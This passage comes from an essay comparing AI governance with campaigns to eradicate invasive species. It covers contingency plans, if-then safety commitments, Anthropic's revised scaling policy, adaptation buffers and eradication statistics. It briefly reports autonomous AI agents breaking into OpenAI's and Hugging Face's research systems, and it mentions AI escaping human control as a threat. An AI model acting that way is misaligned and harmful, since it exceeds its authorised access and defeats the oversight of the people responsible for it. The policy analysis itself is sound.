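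They first made their case against acting on forecasts in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. There is no record of similar events from which to estimate the chance of human extinction by AI, and no theory of AI comparable to the well-tested physics used to calculate the chance of an asteroid strike. That leaves personal judgement, which they consider no more than guesswork with a number attached. They also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could reasonably be expected to accept, and that a contested guess does not qualify.

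On this argument, the survey of risk estimates that Scher and colleagues cite in support of a halt is unreliable evidence. But if the estimates are unreliable, they can't show that the risk is small either. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore need another reason to put the burden of proof on those who would restrict AI, and the reason they give is that restriction does harm.

They argue mainly against what they call nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can have powerful AI, such as licences for developers, export controls on chips and bans on open-weight models. They think such limits are hard to enforce, because the methods are widely known and training a given capability keeps getting cheaper. Limits also concentrate power in the few companies allowed to build the models. Narayanan and Kapoor call this kind of protection brittle. If everyone relies on those few companies, a flaw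 in one model affects all its users at once, and a society that has relied on keeping a capability scarce will have prepared few other defences for when it leaks.

Those who favour waiting would rather strengthen the defences around AI. A model that finds flaws in software is useful to criminals, but it also lets the software's owners find and repair the flaws first. If a government keeps such models from criminals by keeping them from nearly everyone, many owners lose that chance. Mirex bait similarly killed the fire ant's competitors along with the fire ant, though this analogy is not evidence about software. The argument works better in some fields than in others, because an owner can patch a program in days, whereas people can't acquire immunity to a new disease nearly so fast.

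In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint article with some of their opponents, the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely rapid progress. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* accepts that AI able to do nearly everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it were built and deployed in the near future. This is a substantial concession, because it means the case for waiting also depends on a forecast that no such system is close. Both groups also want governments to be able to detect a sudden acceleration inside an AI company.

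### Evidence-based policy and the evidence dilemma

A more moderate version of this position is about how governments should use evidence. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, including Narayanan, want scientific understanding rather than hype to shape AI policy. In 2024, many of the same researchers had asked governments to look at marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. For example, a model that gives instructions for making a poison adds little risk if anyone can find the same instructions with a search engine.

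Bommasani and colleagues want governments to help produce the evidence rather than just wait for it. Governments would encourage companies to test models before release and to disclose more about their safety practices. They would also protect outside researchers who look for faults in good faith, and would monitor harm once people are using a model.

The *International AI Safety Report*, which a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio writes for governments, calls the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma". Its second edition (2026) describes AI as changing quickly while evidence about its risks and possible remedies comes in slowly. A government that acts on weak evidence may adopt measures that don't work or do harm, but one that waits for strong evidence may leave people exposed to the risks. This is Collingridge's dilemma again, with the added difficulty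 that a study of one model may be out of date by the time it appears.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell had objected to the earlier calls. They value evidence but doubt that the available evidence is a fair sample of the risks. Companies choose what to disclose about their own models. Harms that are simple to measure or have happened before are also easier to study, so policymakers who require a high standard of proof will systematically neglect diffuse or new ones. Casper and colleagues also point out that tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s called for more evidence to delay regulation. That history is a reason to ask who is demanding evidence, though it doesn't show that a particular demand is wrong.

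Casper and colleagues' most useful point is that a government that insists on proof before it makes any rule can delay the rules that would produce the proof. If a company need not report incidents or let outsiders examine its models, the public may never see the evidence that would justify requiring either. They would accept weaker evidence for rules about process, such as registration, documentation and incident reports, than for rules that restrict what developers may build, and they list 15 process goals for regulation.

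On disclosure, they want much the same thing as Bommasani and colleagues. A government that follows either group will pass some laws before anyone has shown harm. The two groups disagree about restrictions, and about whether a government that has only collected evidence will still be able to impose them effectively when the evidence comes in.

### What the position must assume

Waiting works only if harm becomes visible while action can still succeed. This requires someone to be looking in the right place and able to tell what caused the harm. The early harm also has to be small enough to survive. Above all, the response has to be faster than the spread. The fire ant's sting was obvious to anyone who stepped on a mound, but by the time enough people had complained for Congress to act, the ants covered an area that no available method could clear.

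Narayanan and Kapoor argue that slow adoption gives people time to respond to harm. A hospital that finds its sepsis tool is missing patients can switch it off, and other hospitals can learn from the failure before they buy one. But a criminal who downloads an open-weight model doesn't have to persuade a committee or rebuild a factory before using it, and an AI company can use a new model in its own research long before its customers see it. In those cases the harm may be hidden at first, and outsiders may be unable to switch the model off.

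## The case for preparing, setting triggers and adapting

A government may doubt that it could respond quickly enough once AI does serious harm, yet lack the evidence to restrict AI today. It can still plan its response now and agree on a trigger, a finding that will put the plan into effect. It can also assume that a capability will spread regardless, and use the time before it does to limit the damage. Many people recommend both approaches, and both depend on early warning.

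### Contingency plans in biosecurity

Officials in Darwin had to obtain legal powers and money after divers found the mussel, and officials in California had to treat a seaweed as an oil spill. A contingency plan settles such matters beforehand. The plans that Hester and Bland describe set out how officials will investigate a suspected pest, respond to the emergency, prove that the pest has gone and proceed if it hasn't. For the most feared pests and diseases, many governments have decided in advance to eradicate them. Once a laboratory confirms foot-and-mouth disease in Australia or New Zealand, officials don't need to debate whether to try. The United States has the same policy for the khapra beetle, which eats stored grain, and Canada has it for avian influenza.

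Preparation also makes searching faster. Australia keeps a national database of livestock movements, so officials can trace where an infected animal came from and which farms it may have exposed.

Taxpayers and the industries that stand to lose most usually share the cost of dealing with outbreaks, while the importers and travellers who let pests in pay nothing. Hester and Bland think this is inefficient, and describe a proposal to make importers and shipowners buy insurance, with higher premiums for riskier cargoes. The pooled money would pay for dealing with outbreaks.

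A plan should also include conditions for giving up, because managers are reluctant to abandon a campaign they have spent heavily on. One weed model calculates the infested area above which eradication is no longer worth attempting, based on the cost of control and the damage the weed would do.

Hester and Bland expect eradication to succeed more often where a plan exists, but they cite a review of 136 programmes that found no significant effect of preparedness. Governments also tend to write plans for the diseases they most want to eradicate, so it is hard to tell how much of any success is due to the plan.

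### Preparing to regulate AI

In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI propose similar preparation for AI. They start from four assumptions. Within ten years, AI might change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to govern them. A technology with large military uses will eventually need some government oversight. Finally, governments need years to hire experts, set up secure testing and write workable legal powers. If governments wait until the risks are unmistakable, Winter and Bullock warn, "the decisive window for proportionate action will likely have closed".

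The fourth assumption is the easiest to support. In *The closing window for AI governance*, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, notes that the EU's AI Act took more than three years to pass. The centre also thinks the EU's efforts may have been premature and could commit Europe to rules that don't match how AI develops. Slow lawmaking is a reason both to start early and to leave the details open.

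Winter and Bullock would hold back from heavy regulation for now but spend freely on the ability to regulate. Companies building the most advanced models would report their test results and security measures to the government. They estimate that an abandoned American rule of this kind would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. Auditors would check the companies' safety plans, and the law would protect employees who report serious dangers even when nobody has broken a law. Governments would hire more technical staff than they currently need and perhaps keep a reserve of outside experts for emergencies. The budget is the "radical" part, because Winter and Bullock think the stakes justify paying for a measure even if there is a 95% chance that the money is wasted.

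One objection is that regulators with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that reporting rules and whistleblower protections are hard to abuse, and that elected politicians should supervise the agencies. They deliberately left out broader emergency powers, which a government could turn against its opponents. Leaving these out makes their plan safer but less complete. A government that followed it would know more about a dangerous model, but might still need a new law to stop it. Darwin's cabinet changed the law within days, but Winter and Bullock point out that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in all of 2023.

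### A trigger worked through

Winter and Bullock suggest that some rules should take effect only when a specified event occurs. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) works through an example. Under an if-then commitment, if a model has capability X, its developer must have safeguards Y in place, and must delay releasing or even developing the model until it does. People who disagree about how soon X will arrive can still agree on the rule, because those who think X is far off expect the rule to impose little burden. Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023, and discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic, the first AI company to adopt such a policy.

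Karnofsky's example is a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. He imagines a malicious person with a college education, about US$50,000 and six months to spare, but no deep expertise. The model crosses the threshold if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

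Nobody can measure this directly, since the experiment would require volunteers to make and release weapons. Researchers could instead give novices similar laboratory tasks with harmless substitutes and compare those who had the model's help with those who didn't. Such trials are slow and expensive, so when Karnofsky wrote, testers mostly relied on simpler tests, such as questions about biology and chemistry. Because these are easier than the real task, a model that does badly on them probably couldn't advise a weapon-maker, but doing well doesn't show that a model could.

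Under the prepared action, the company may offer the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get the dangerous advice, and it must store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A company that can't meet both conditions should not release or even keep the model, so it would probably have to pause development as it neared the threshold.

The trigger also has to leave enough time for this work. Suppose a company needs six months for a laboratory trial and then nine months to build the safeguards. Its quick tests must give at least 15 months' warning before a model reaches the threshold. If they give only ten, the company must either start building the safeguards before the trial ends or pause for five months. Karnofsky therefore recommends a "buffer", which means acting when tests suggest that the capability is near.

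### What happened to the triggers

Anthropic published its policy in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar policies. The policies differed in how much they settled beforehand. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI matched particular capabilities to particular safeguards, while Google DeepMind planned to choose its safeguards case by case.

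*Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company's trigger for weapons advice worked. Its models began passing most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. In May 2025 it switched on the safeguards it had prepared, including filters that check users' questions and the model's answers, although it had no proof that any model had crossed the threshold. It also supported a laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models come out before they finish.

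Anthropic had therefore acted on a warning, using safeguards that it says the policy had pushed it to develop. It had also hoped that reaching a threshold would help it persuade other companies and governments to act, but its results were too uncertain to make a strong case.

Anthropic's promises about more advanced models did not last. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 the company dropped the implied promise to pause. It argued that one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards it would eventually need, such as protecting weights from the most capable state hackers. It also feared that if it stopped alone, less responsible developers would take the lead. At the same time it removed the lower of its two thresholds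 for AI that does AI research, which a model would reach if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. It kept the higher one, which a model would reach if it could fit two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

A trigger can fail because the company that set it later changes it. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave one reason for such a change. If the company declared that a model had crossed a high threshold, it would have had to adopt very costly safeguards or stop, so it had an incentive not to declare it. A country with foot-and-mouth disease has more reason to act quickly, because it loses export markets until it can show that the disease has gone. It also has a reliable test for the virus, while nobody has an equally reliable test for a dangerous capability.

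Triggers written into law can go out of date. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have covered only models costing more than US$100 million to train. The governor vetoed it. A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than US$6 million. Winter and Bullock conclude that an agency should set such definitions and update them regularly. However, this power would also let the agency loosen a trigger quickly.

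Karnofsky had never expected voluntary commitments to hold back companies racing for large commercial opportunities. He wrote in 2024 that the approach would need regulation, and probably international coordination. A law binding every developer would remove much of the disadvantage of being the only one to stop, and outside auditors could judge whether a model had crossed the threshold. Williams and Freund think it is better for a company to admit that it may not pause than to leave in place a promise it would break. They welcome the risk reports that Anthropic now promises every three to six months, but doubt that a report of unacceptable risk would cause as much alarm as a pause.

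### Assuming that a capability will spread

Pest managers who can't eradicate a species can still try containment, impact reduction or mitigation. Containment has to continue indefinitely, with most of the searching and treatment at the edge of the invasion. American managers have slowed the spread of spongy moths by setting traps close to the advancing front, but most attempts to contain a species with fences or other physical barriers have failed. Impact reduction has sometimes worked very well, as when Australians controlled the prickly pear cactus with a moth from Argentina. Mitigation can help where the other methods fall short. Extensive rat control did not protect the Seychelles black parrot enough, so conservationists built rat-proof nest boxes, and the parrots bred more successfully.

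In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) recommend reducing the expected harm from an AI capability once it has spread to a given extent, an approach similar to the nest boxes. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, they think that limits on who can develop AI get harder to enforce and that they block good uses along with bad ones.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". The cost of matching a given capability keeps falling, so something that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. During the buffer, people know what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do and can prepare for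 it.

She thinks governments could restrict access to the most advanced models, because training them takes enormous computing clusters that few organisations can build. It is much harder to keep people from gaining a fixed ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, because the number of people and machines to watch grows every year. She compares this to a world in which building a nuclear weapon takes less and less uranium. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

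Toner would use the buffer for large projects, such as helping utilities overhaul their computer security, screening orders for synthetic DNA and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. She offers these as examples, since she isn't a specialist in computer security or biosecurity. To lengthen the buffer, she suggests that developers delay the release of open-weight models, which amounts to partial containment, and that researchers get better at forecasting which dangerous capabilities are coming.

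The same test result can trigger both a company's safeguards and a society's adaptation. OpenAI had reported that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Toner concluded that the buffer for that capability had already begun and that work on defences should start.

### OpenAI and the defender's window

In 2026 OpenAI made a similar argument about computer security in *The Defender's Window*. Its co-founder Greg Brockman wrote the piece after autonomous AI agents broke into OpenAI's research systems and those of another AI company, Hugging Face. He admitted that OpenAI had underestimated its models. Earlier that year it had begun to offer its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders, but other companies had since released open-weight models just a few months behind the leading ones. Brockman urged organisations to use AI to find and fix their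 weaknesses before attackers exploited them. When he had a publicly available model check his own simple website, it found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them in an hour.

Few hospitals could move that fast. OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* acknowledges that some systems can't be patched without disrupting essential services, and asks their owners to add other protections. OpenAI says more than 150 organisations joined the call.

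On 9 September 2026, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that policymakers had a closing window to establish safeguards before AI outpaced the institutions responsible for governing it. OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory safety rules based on what models can do, and called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. It also endorsed four bills that California's legislature had passed. One would require companies that make synthetic DNA to follow federal screening standards, a defence much like one on Toner's list. OpenAI had not endorsed some of these bills before, and Lehane said it changed its mind because of a recent jump in capabilities.

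Lehane saw a technical window, because he thought safeguards could still get ahead of AI, and a political one, because he saw several serious proposals taking shape in Congress. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this argument, since it sells some of the security tools that Brockman recommends. But others also expect the time to be short. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the American think tank CSIS, says most assessments suggest that China either already has similar models or will develop them in slightly less than a year.

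### Where adaptation fails

Adaptation fails if defences take longer to build than the capability takes to spread. A few months may be enough to patch a web browser, but probably not to replace the control systems of a water utility. Toner accepts this, and adds that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving hardly any buffer. She would not be optimistic if several such threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil.

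Even good defences may not be enough when a single successful attack would be catastrophic. Suppose they stop 99.9% of attempts. A bank that faces 1,000 attempted frauds can expect about one to succeed, and can cover the loss. If 1,000 people each had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of starting a pandemic and all of them tried, the probability that at least one would succeed would be about 63%.

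Toner answers that trying to keep the capability scarce indefinitely would also fail, and would require increasingly intrusive surveillance, so people will need the defences anyway. Some defences can also stop an attack before it starts. Karnofsky points out that tight enough restrictions on DNA synthesis and other key materials could make such weapons infeasible even for someone with expert advice. These restrictions are also a form of containment, but they apply to physical materials, which can't be downloaded.

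Toner does not extend her argument to AI that escapes human control. People have long experience of adapting to criminals' use of new tools, but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves. She is much less confident that adaptation would help in that case.

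## How fast eradication becomes infeasible as a species spreads

People who would act early and people who would wait disagree partly about how quickly the chance of eradication falls as an invader spreads. This can be measured, and ecologists have studied it using records of past campaigns. They agree that larger infestations are harder to eradicate, but they are much less sure at what size the chance of success drops sharply, or whether starting sooner improves that chance for infestations of the same size.

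### Californian weeds and the 1,000-hectare rule

Weed managers most often quote figures from Rejmánek and Pitcairn's 2002 analysis of 53 infestations of 18 species in California. Crews could usually eradicate infestations smaller than one hectare. They eradicated between a quarter and a third of those covering 1 to 1,000 hectares. Above 1,000 hectares, they were very unlikely to succeed with the resources that agencies normally commit.

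*Successful Eradication of the Asian Longhorn Beetle, Anoplophora glabripennis, from North-Eastern Italy* (Marchioro and Faccoli, 2021) cites a finer breakdown of the same data, in which the chance of success was about 50% for infestations between 0.1 and 1 hectare and about 25% for those between 100 and 1,000 hectares. Ecologists usually call this decline rapid, which is true relative to area, but its speed over time depends on how fast the invader spreads. The second range is a thousand times larger than the first, so an invader has to double its area about ten times to get from one to the other. The chance of eradicating it therefore halves over a decade if its area doubles every year, and in less than a year if it doubles every month. These percentages are rough, because 53 infestations divided among several size classes leave only a few in each.

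Panetta and Timmins (2004) point out in *Evaluating the feasibility of eradication for terrestrial weed incursions* that the 1,000 hectares in this rule are gross area. Gross area is all the ground that crews must search on return visits, and net area is the part they treat. A weed that grows in scattered clumps across a 2,000-hectare valley may have a net area of only 20 hectares, but crews who treat only those 20 hectares will miss the seedlings that come up elsewhere in the valley.

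An Italian campaign shows how far the two can differ. In June 2009 a resident of Cornuda, a small town north of Venice, reported a sick maple. It contained Asian longhorn beetles, whose larvae tunnel through living trees. Officials drew a boundary around all known infested trees and added a two-kilometre buffer. This zone peaked at 7,594 hectares in 2013. According to Marchioro and Faccoli, inspectors surveyed 36,361 trees, most of them twice a year and one by one with binoculars, and found beetles in 1,157. Crews felled those and 1,204 others, mostly because a later rule required clearing every susceptible tree near an infested one. Nobody found another infested tree after 2015, and officials declared the beetle eradicated in 2020.

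The zone was more than seven times the size at which Californian weed campaigns almost always failed. Panetta and Timmins expected such exceptions among weeds. They thought the limit might be nearer 100 hectares for some weeds of natural ecosystems, but that crews might clear more than 1,000 hectares of a plant that is easy to see, takes years to produce seed and has seeds that soon die. The beetle has similar weaknesses. It leaves round holes as wide as a pencil, it takes at least a year to mature, and the adults seldom leave the tree they emerged from.

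### Two larger analyses

In *When are eradication campaigns successful?*, Pluess, Cannon and colleagues (2012) used 136 campaigns against 75 species of invertebrates, plants and plant diseases to test several common beliefs about eradication. They rated each infestation's extent on a four-step scale: one isolated site, up to ten sites in a region, more than ten across a country, and several countries. (An American state or Canadian province counted as a country.) They also recorded how quickly the campaign began, how well prepared the authorities were, and whether it took place on an island.

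About half the campaigns (49%) succeeded, and extent was the only one of the four factors with a clear effect. The odds of success fell by an estimated two-fifths, roughly, with each step up the scale, so a campaign with an even chance at one step would have about a 36% chance at the next. Even among the national campaigns, which faced large infestations, 32% succeeded.

Campaigns that began quickly did no better than slow ones, and Hester and Bland cite the finding that those with a plan for the particular species did no better either, but both estimates were imprecise. The data were compatible with a plan being a slight disadvantage, and also with it having a benefit larger than the estimated effect of extent. The range for reaction time was similarly wide. Pluess and colleagues suggest that having a plan may matter less than whether it is carried out, which they could not measure.

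In October 2012, most of the same team published a second analysis, *Which Factors Affect the Success or Failure of Eradication Campaigns* (Pluess, Jarošík and colleagues, 2012), with a larger dataset and a different method. It covered 173 campaigns against 94 species, of which 88 (50.9% of campaigns) succeeded. The team used classification trees, in which a computer program looks for the yes-or-no question that best separates successes from failures, splits the campaigns by the answer, and repeats the search within each group. The program had 29 factors to choose from. The team also combined hundreds of small trees to estimate the effect of one factor while averaging out the others.

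When the program could use any factor, it split the campaigns first by setting. People eradicated 91.7% of infestations in greenhouses and other indoor sites, and did better on farms and in towns than in natural habitats. Extent mattered on outdoor man-made land in Europe and the Americas, where local campaigns did better than regional and national ones, as expected, but so did international campaigns. Pluess and colleagues suspect that countries cooperate mainly against high-priority pests, such as the boll weevil, and spend more on them. There were only 11 international campaigns, so their better results may also be due to chance.

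They then made the program begin with factors that managers can influence. It split the campaigns by infested area, at 4,905 hectares. Campaigns against infestations smaller than that succeeded 66.7% of the time, compared with 32.5% for larger ones. Among the smaller infestations, close to 90% of campaigns succeeded where officials had banned the movement of plants and equipment that might carry the pest. Among the larger ones, 46.6% of campaigns succeeded if they began within 11 months, but only 15.2% if they began later.

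Across the whole dataset, success was likely if a campaign began within about four years and unlikely if it began later. Once an invasion was more than 50 years old, further delay made no visible difference. In this second analysis, campaigns with little or no preparation also did worse.

### Why the analyses disagree about speed

One reason is that in January the team looked for a single effect of reaction time across all campaigns. If a fast start helps mainly against large infestations, as the October figures suggest, the many small ones in the dataset would dilute the effect. Classification trees can find an effect that appears in only one group. They can also use campaigns with missing information, which the team had to leave out in January.

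A method this flexible also finds accidental patterns. The program tried many dividing lines and kept those that best fitted these 173 campaigns, so another set of campaigns would probably produce figures other than 4,905 hectares and 11 months. Pluess and colleagues checked for this by repeatedly building trees from part of the data and testing them on the rest. The trees that began with manageable factors correctly identified about two-thirds of both the successes and the failures, compared with the half that guessing would have got right. The patterns are probably real, but the 11-month figure is too uncertain to use as a deadline.

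The measure of speed is also poor. Both analyses counted from the pest's arrival if the date was known, and otherwise from its discovery. Suppose a beetle spreads unnoticed for ten years and officials attack it a month after somebody finds it. This could be recorded as a one-month response, even though the infestation is already large. In the January data, 74% of campaigns began within a year and reaction time was only weakly correlated with extent, so many officials had evidently reacted fast to pests that they had found late.

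The evidence that small infestations are easier to eradicate is therefore stronger than the evidence that a fast response helps by itself. This makes sense if a fast response helps mainly by keeping the infestation small. A government may gain more from finding invaders earlier than from responding faster after discovery, although neither analysis tested this directly.

### How the records distort the effect of size

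In both analyses, the team counted any campaign still running in December 2009 as a failure, which they acknowledge may bias the data towards failure. The Italian beetle campaign was six months old then, so it would have counted as a failure even though it later succeeded. The January dataset includes ten campaigns against the same species, with a success rate of 10%. Marchioro and Faccoli report that by 2021 the beetle persisted in only four of the eleven countries outside its native range where people had found it, so 10% is probably much too low.

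This rule probably also exaggerates the effect of size. Large campaigns tend to take longer, so more of them would have been unfinished at the cut-off.

If an infestation grew during a campaign, the October figures use the largest area Pluess and colleagues recorded. A failing campaign lets the pest spread, so failure itself may have put some infestations in the large group. The Italian zone, for example, grew from 4,105 hectares in 2009 to 7,594 in 2013, crossing the 4,905-hectare line. Area records were also missing for 73 of the 173 campaigns, and many of the others gave the treated area because nobody knew the full extent at the start.

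A more recent study avoids part of this problem because park staff recorded the size of each infestation when they began treating it. In *Management inputs, site conditions, and fire history shape outcomes*, Valliere, Parra and Algiers (2026) revisited 279 weed infestations in 2023 that crews had treated over nearly 20 years in the Santa Monica Mountains, near Los Angeles. The larger or denser an infestation was at the start, the less likely it was to be gone. Crews spent about as many hours per hectare on large sites as on small ones, so neglect doesn't explain the difference. Weeds also survived more often on steep slopes, probably because crews had trouble reaching them, and on land that had burned frequently.

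### Small patches that survive and large populations that don't

Although 86% of the Santa Monica infestations had shrunk, only 23% had disappeared completely. That 23% is surprisingly low, because the sites averaged about half a hectare, and the Californian data from 2002 suggest a success rate of 50% or more at that size. Valliere and colleagues explain that most of the weeds were already widespread in the area, and that eradication was often not the main aim. The feasibility of eradication depends on the extent of the whole population, including the parts that nobody is treating, because weeds on the next hill can reseed a cleared patch.

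Mammals on islands are at the other extreme. Pluess and colleagues cite a database of 952 attempts to eradicate vertebrates from islands, most of them targeting mammals, with 784 successes and 88 failures. The success rate is 89.9% if we exclude the 80 attempts recorded as neither, and 82% if we count them as failures, as Pluess and colleagues did with unfinished campaigns in their own data. Attempts to remove Norway rats succeeded 95% of the time, and attempts to remove house mice 81%. The Galápagos plant record that Davis and colleagues cited works out to a success rate of only 13%.

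Eradication is easier on islands because they are isolated and have definite edges, unlike most continental habitats, as *Species eradication for ecosystem restoration* explains. Some mainland habitats, such as alpine lakes, have the same advantage. People stocked these lakes with trout for anglers, and once governments banned stocking, crews using nets and electric currents could remove every trout from a lake within several years.

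Yet the January analysis found no advantage for islands among invertebrates, plants and plant diseases, and the October analysis estimated a slightly lower chance of success there than on the mainland. The sea keeps out rats better than it keeps out insects or spores that people bring in on cargo. Rats also leave nothing in the soil that can grow into a new generation years later. Being on an island probably helps only when it stops the pest from coming back and crews can reach every individual.

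Eradication can succeed even over a very large area. Trappers eradicated the coypu, a large South American rodent, from Britain in the 1980s in a campaign that covered about 19,000 square kilometres, nearly 400 times the 4,905 hectares at which success rates fell by half in the October analysis. Britain had also eradicated the muskrat, another rodent, but failed with the American mink. Bomford and O'Brien, in *Eradication of Australia's Vertebrate Pests*, cite the ecologist Michael Usher's explanation that coypus and muskrats breed fast but don't travel far, while mink breed more slowly but disperse over much longer distances. On this account, dispersal is a greater obstacle than breeding, because trappers can clear one district after another only if the animals don't move back into the cleared ones.

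### The conditions for eradication

Bomford and O'Brien wrote in the 1990s, when they knew of no well-established introduced vertebrate that anyone had eradicated from a continent. They proposed six conditions for deciding whether to try:

1. People remove individuals faster than the population replaces them, however many or few remain.
2. No new individuals enter the area.
3. Every individual that can reproduce is at risk from the methods in use.
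4. People can detect the species when it is rare.
5. Eradication is better value than controlling the species indefinitely.
6. The public, politicians and the law will support the campaign.

The first three are essential. If one of the others is missing, eradication becomes much harder to achieve or to justify.

As an example of the first condition, suppose a population grows by 40% a year. A hundred animals become 140, so hunters must kill 40 of them, or about 29%, just to get back to a hundred. In general, if a population grows by a fraction g each year, people must remove g/(1 + g) of the population after growth to keep it level. The table applies this formula to growth rates that Bomford and O'Brien report for populations already being culled.

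| Population | Growth per year | Share to remove each year to hold it level |
|---|---|---|
| Feral horses | 20% | 17% |
| Feral donkeys | 23% | 19% |
| Worked example | 40% | 29% |
| Feral goats | 75% | 43% |
| Feral pigs | 86% | 46% |

Keeping the population constant only delays the problem. Suppose 10,000 animals grow by 40% a year and hunters kill half of them annually. The population would fall by 30% a year and take 26 years to drop below one animal. If hunters killed 80% a year, it would take eight.

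In practice, the share of a population that hunters can kill falls as the animals become scarce. Hunters took 12 years to clear goats from Raoul Island, a New Zealand island of less than 3,000 hectares. Survivors of each cull learned to avoid people and dogs. The vegetation grew back, which gave the goats more cover and so much more food that their birth rate doubled. Finding and killing the last goat took 1,000 days of hunting. Eradication therefore requires hunters to kill animals faster than the population can replace them at every density. A campaign that kills most of a population each year at the start can still stall near the end, when hunters find fewer animals than are born.

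The second condition explains some oddities in the success rates. California had successfully eradicated insects 27 times by the mid-1980s, but 15 of those campaigns were against the oriental fruit fly, which kept reappearing. Each of the 15 may have been a real success, but they did not rid the state of the fly permanently. *Progress toward Environmental Weed Eradication in New Zealand* ranks preventing re-entry as the most important factor in any weed campaign, ahead of the size of the infestation and the lifespan of the seeds.

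The third condition fails if even a few breeding animals avoid traps or resist poison, because their offspring may do the same. Conservation workers on Kapiti Island, also in New Zealand, therefore used traps, poison and trained dogs against possums, so that an animal that escaped one method was still exposed to the others. Weeds with long-lived seeds are a harder case because crews can kill every visible plant and still leave thousands of buried seeds, so they must keep returning until the last seed has sprouted or died.

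Without the fourth condition, people can't tell whether the population is still shrinking or when to stop. The fifth involves comparing one large expense now with smaller ones that continue indefinitely. Failing to meet the sixth can defeat a technically sound campaign. When the United States Navy began shooting feral goats from helicopters on San Clemente Island, off California, a group called Give Our Animals Time sued. The navy had to use only non-lethal methods, which didn't work.

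Bomford and O'Brien judged that feral goats on the Australian mainland probably failed the first condition, and failed the second because domestic goats would keep escaping. Rabbits would probably survive in places where no method could reach them all. Eradication looked more promising for foxes in one 20,400-hectare reserve. Staff believed they had removed every resident fox, but they had to keep laying bait on the surrounding land to stop others from moving in.

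The conditions also suggest why the size of an infestation predicts success so well. As a species spreads, crews have more ground to search for the last survivors and a longer boundary to guard. The species is more likely to reach cliffs, swamps or gardens where the usual methods fail, and more landowners have to cooperate. Area is an easy proxy for these difficulties, which would explain why it predicts poorly in cases such as the coypu, where trappers could still overcome them.

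### Allee effects

The first condition is easier to meet if a population stops growing once it becomes small enough, which ecologists call an Allee effect. This can happen when scattered animals can't find mates. If the effect is strong, deaths outnumber births below some threshold, and the population dies out without further intervention.

Boucekkine, Ruan and Sahlin (2026), in *Multilateral governance of invasive alien species management*, include such a threshold in a model of an invader that moves between two countries. Apart from migration and control, the population x in each country changes at the rate

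r · x · (1 − x/K) · (x − A)/K

where r sets the pace of growth, K is the largest population the country can support, and A is the threshold. When x is between A and K, every factor is positive and the population grows. When x is below A, the last factor becomes negative and the population shrinks. If K is 10,000 and A is 200, trappers who reduce the population to 150 don't have to find the remaining 150, provided that too few migrants arrive to lift it back over the threshold.

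Unless the model includes a threshold below which the population dies out, any survivors eventually rebuild it. With such a threshold, a government that starts early enough can leave the last few to die out, but a delay may let the population grow too large for that. The European Union requires strong scientific evidence of harm before it lists a species for joint control, and Boucekkine and colleagues conclude that a long wait for that evidence may make eradication unlikely whatever governments do later. They also find that countries that cooperate can eradicate the invader from a wider range of starting populations.

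Boucekkine and colleagues' conclusion about late action depends partly on their assumption that the cost of control rises without limit as removal approaches its maximum rate. As a result, no government in the model ever kills the last animal directly. They say they chose this assumption partly for technical convenience. In practice, hunters on Raoul Island killed the last goat, with great effort, and people have cleared invasive species from hundreds of other islands. The model shows how an Allee effect could create a point of no return, but not how often one exists.

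Field evidence is mixed. Along the edge of the spongy moth's range in the United States, researchers found signs that patches below a critical size die out by themselves. The same effect may help explain why so many of the moth's new populations in the west disappear without spraying. However, Pluess and colleagues cite an unpublished analysis in which strong Allee effects were rare in many groups of animals. For most pests, nobody knows whether there is a threshold or where it is, and a single fertile pair may be enough to restart the population. Managers who stop when only a few animals are left therefore risk losing all their progress.

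## Whether the spread of an AI capability can be reversed

Nobody has yet tried to remove a widely held AI capability, so there is no record of past campaigns to count, as there is for weeds and rats. Whether it is possible depends on how people train, copy and run models. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) covers the question in the most detail. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as Scher and colleagues do, and builds on their proposal to halt large training runs.

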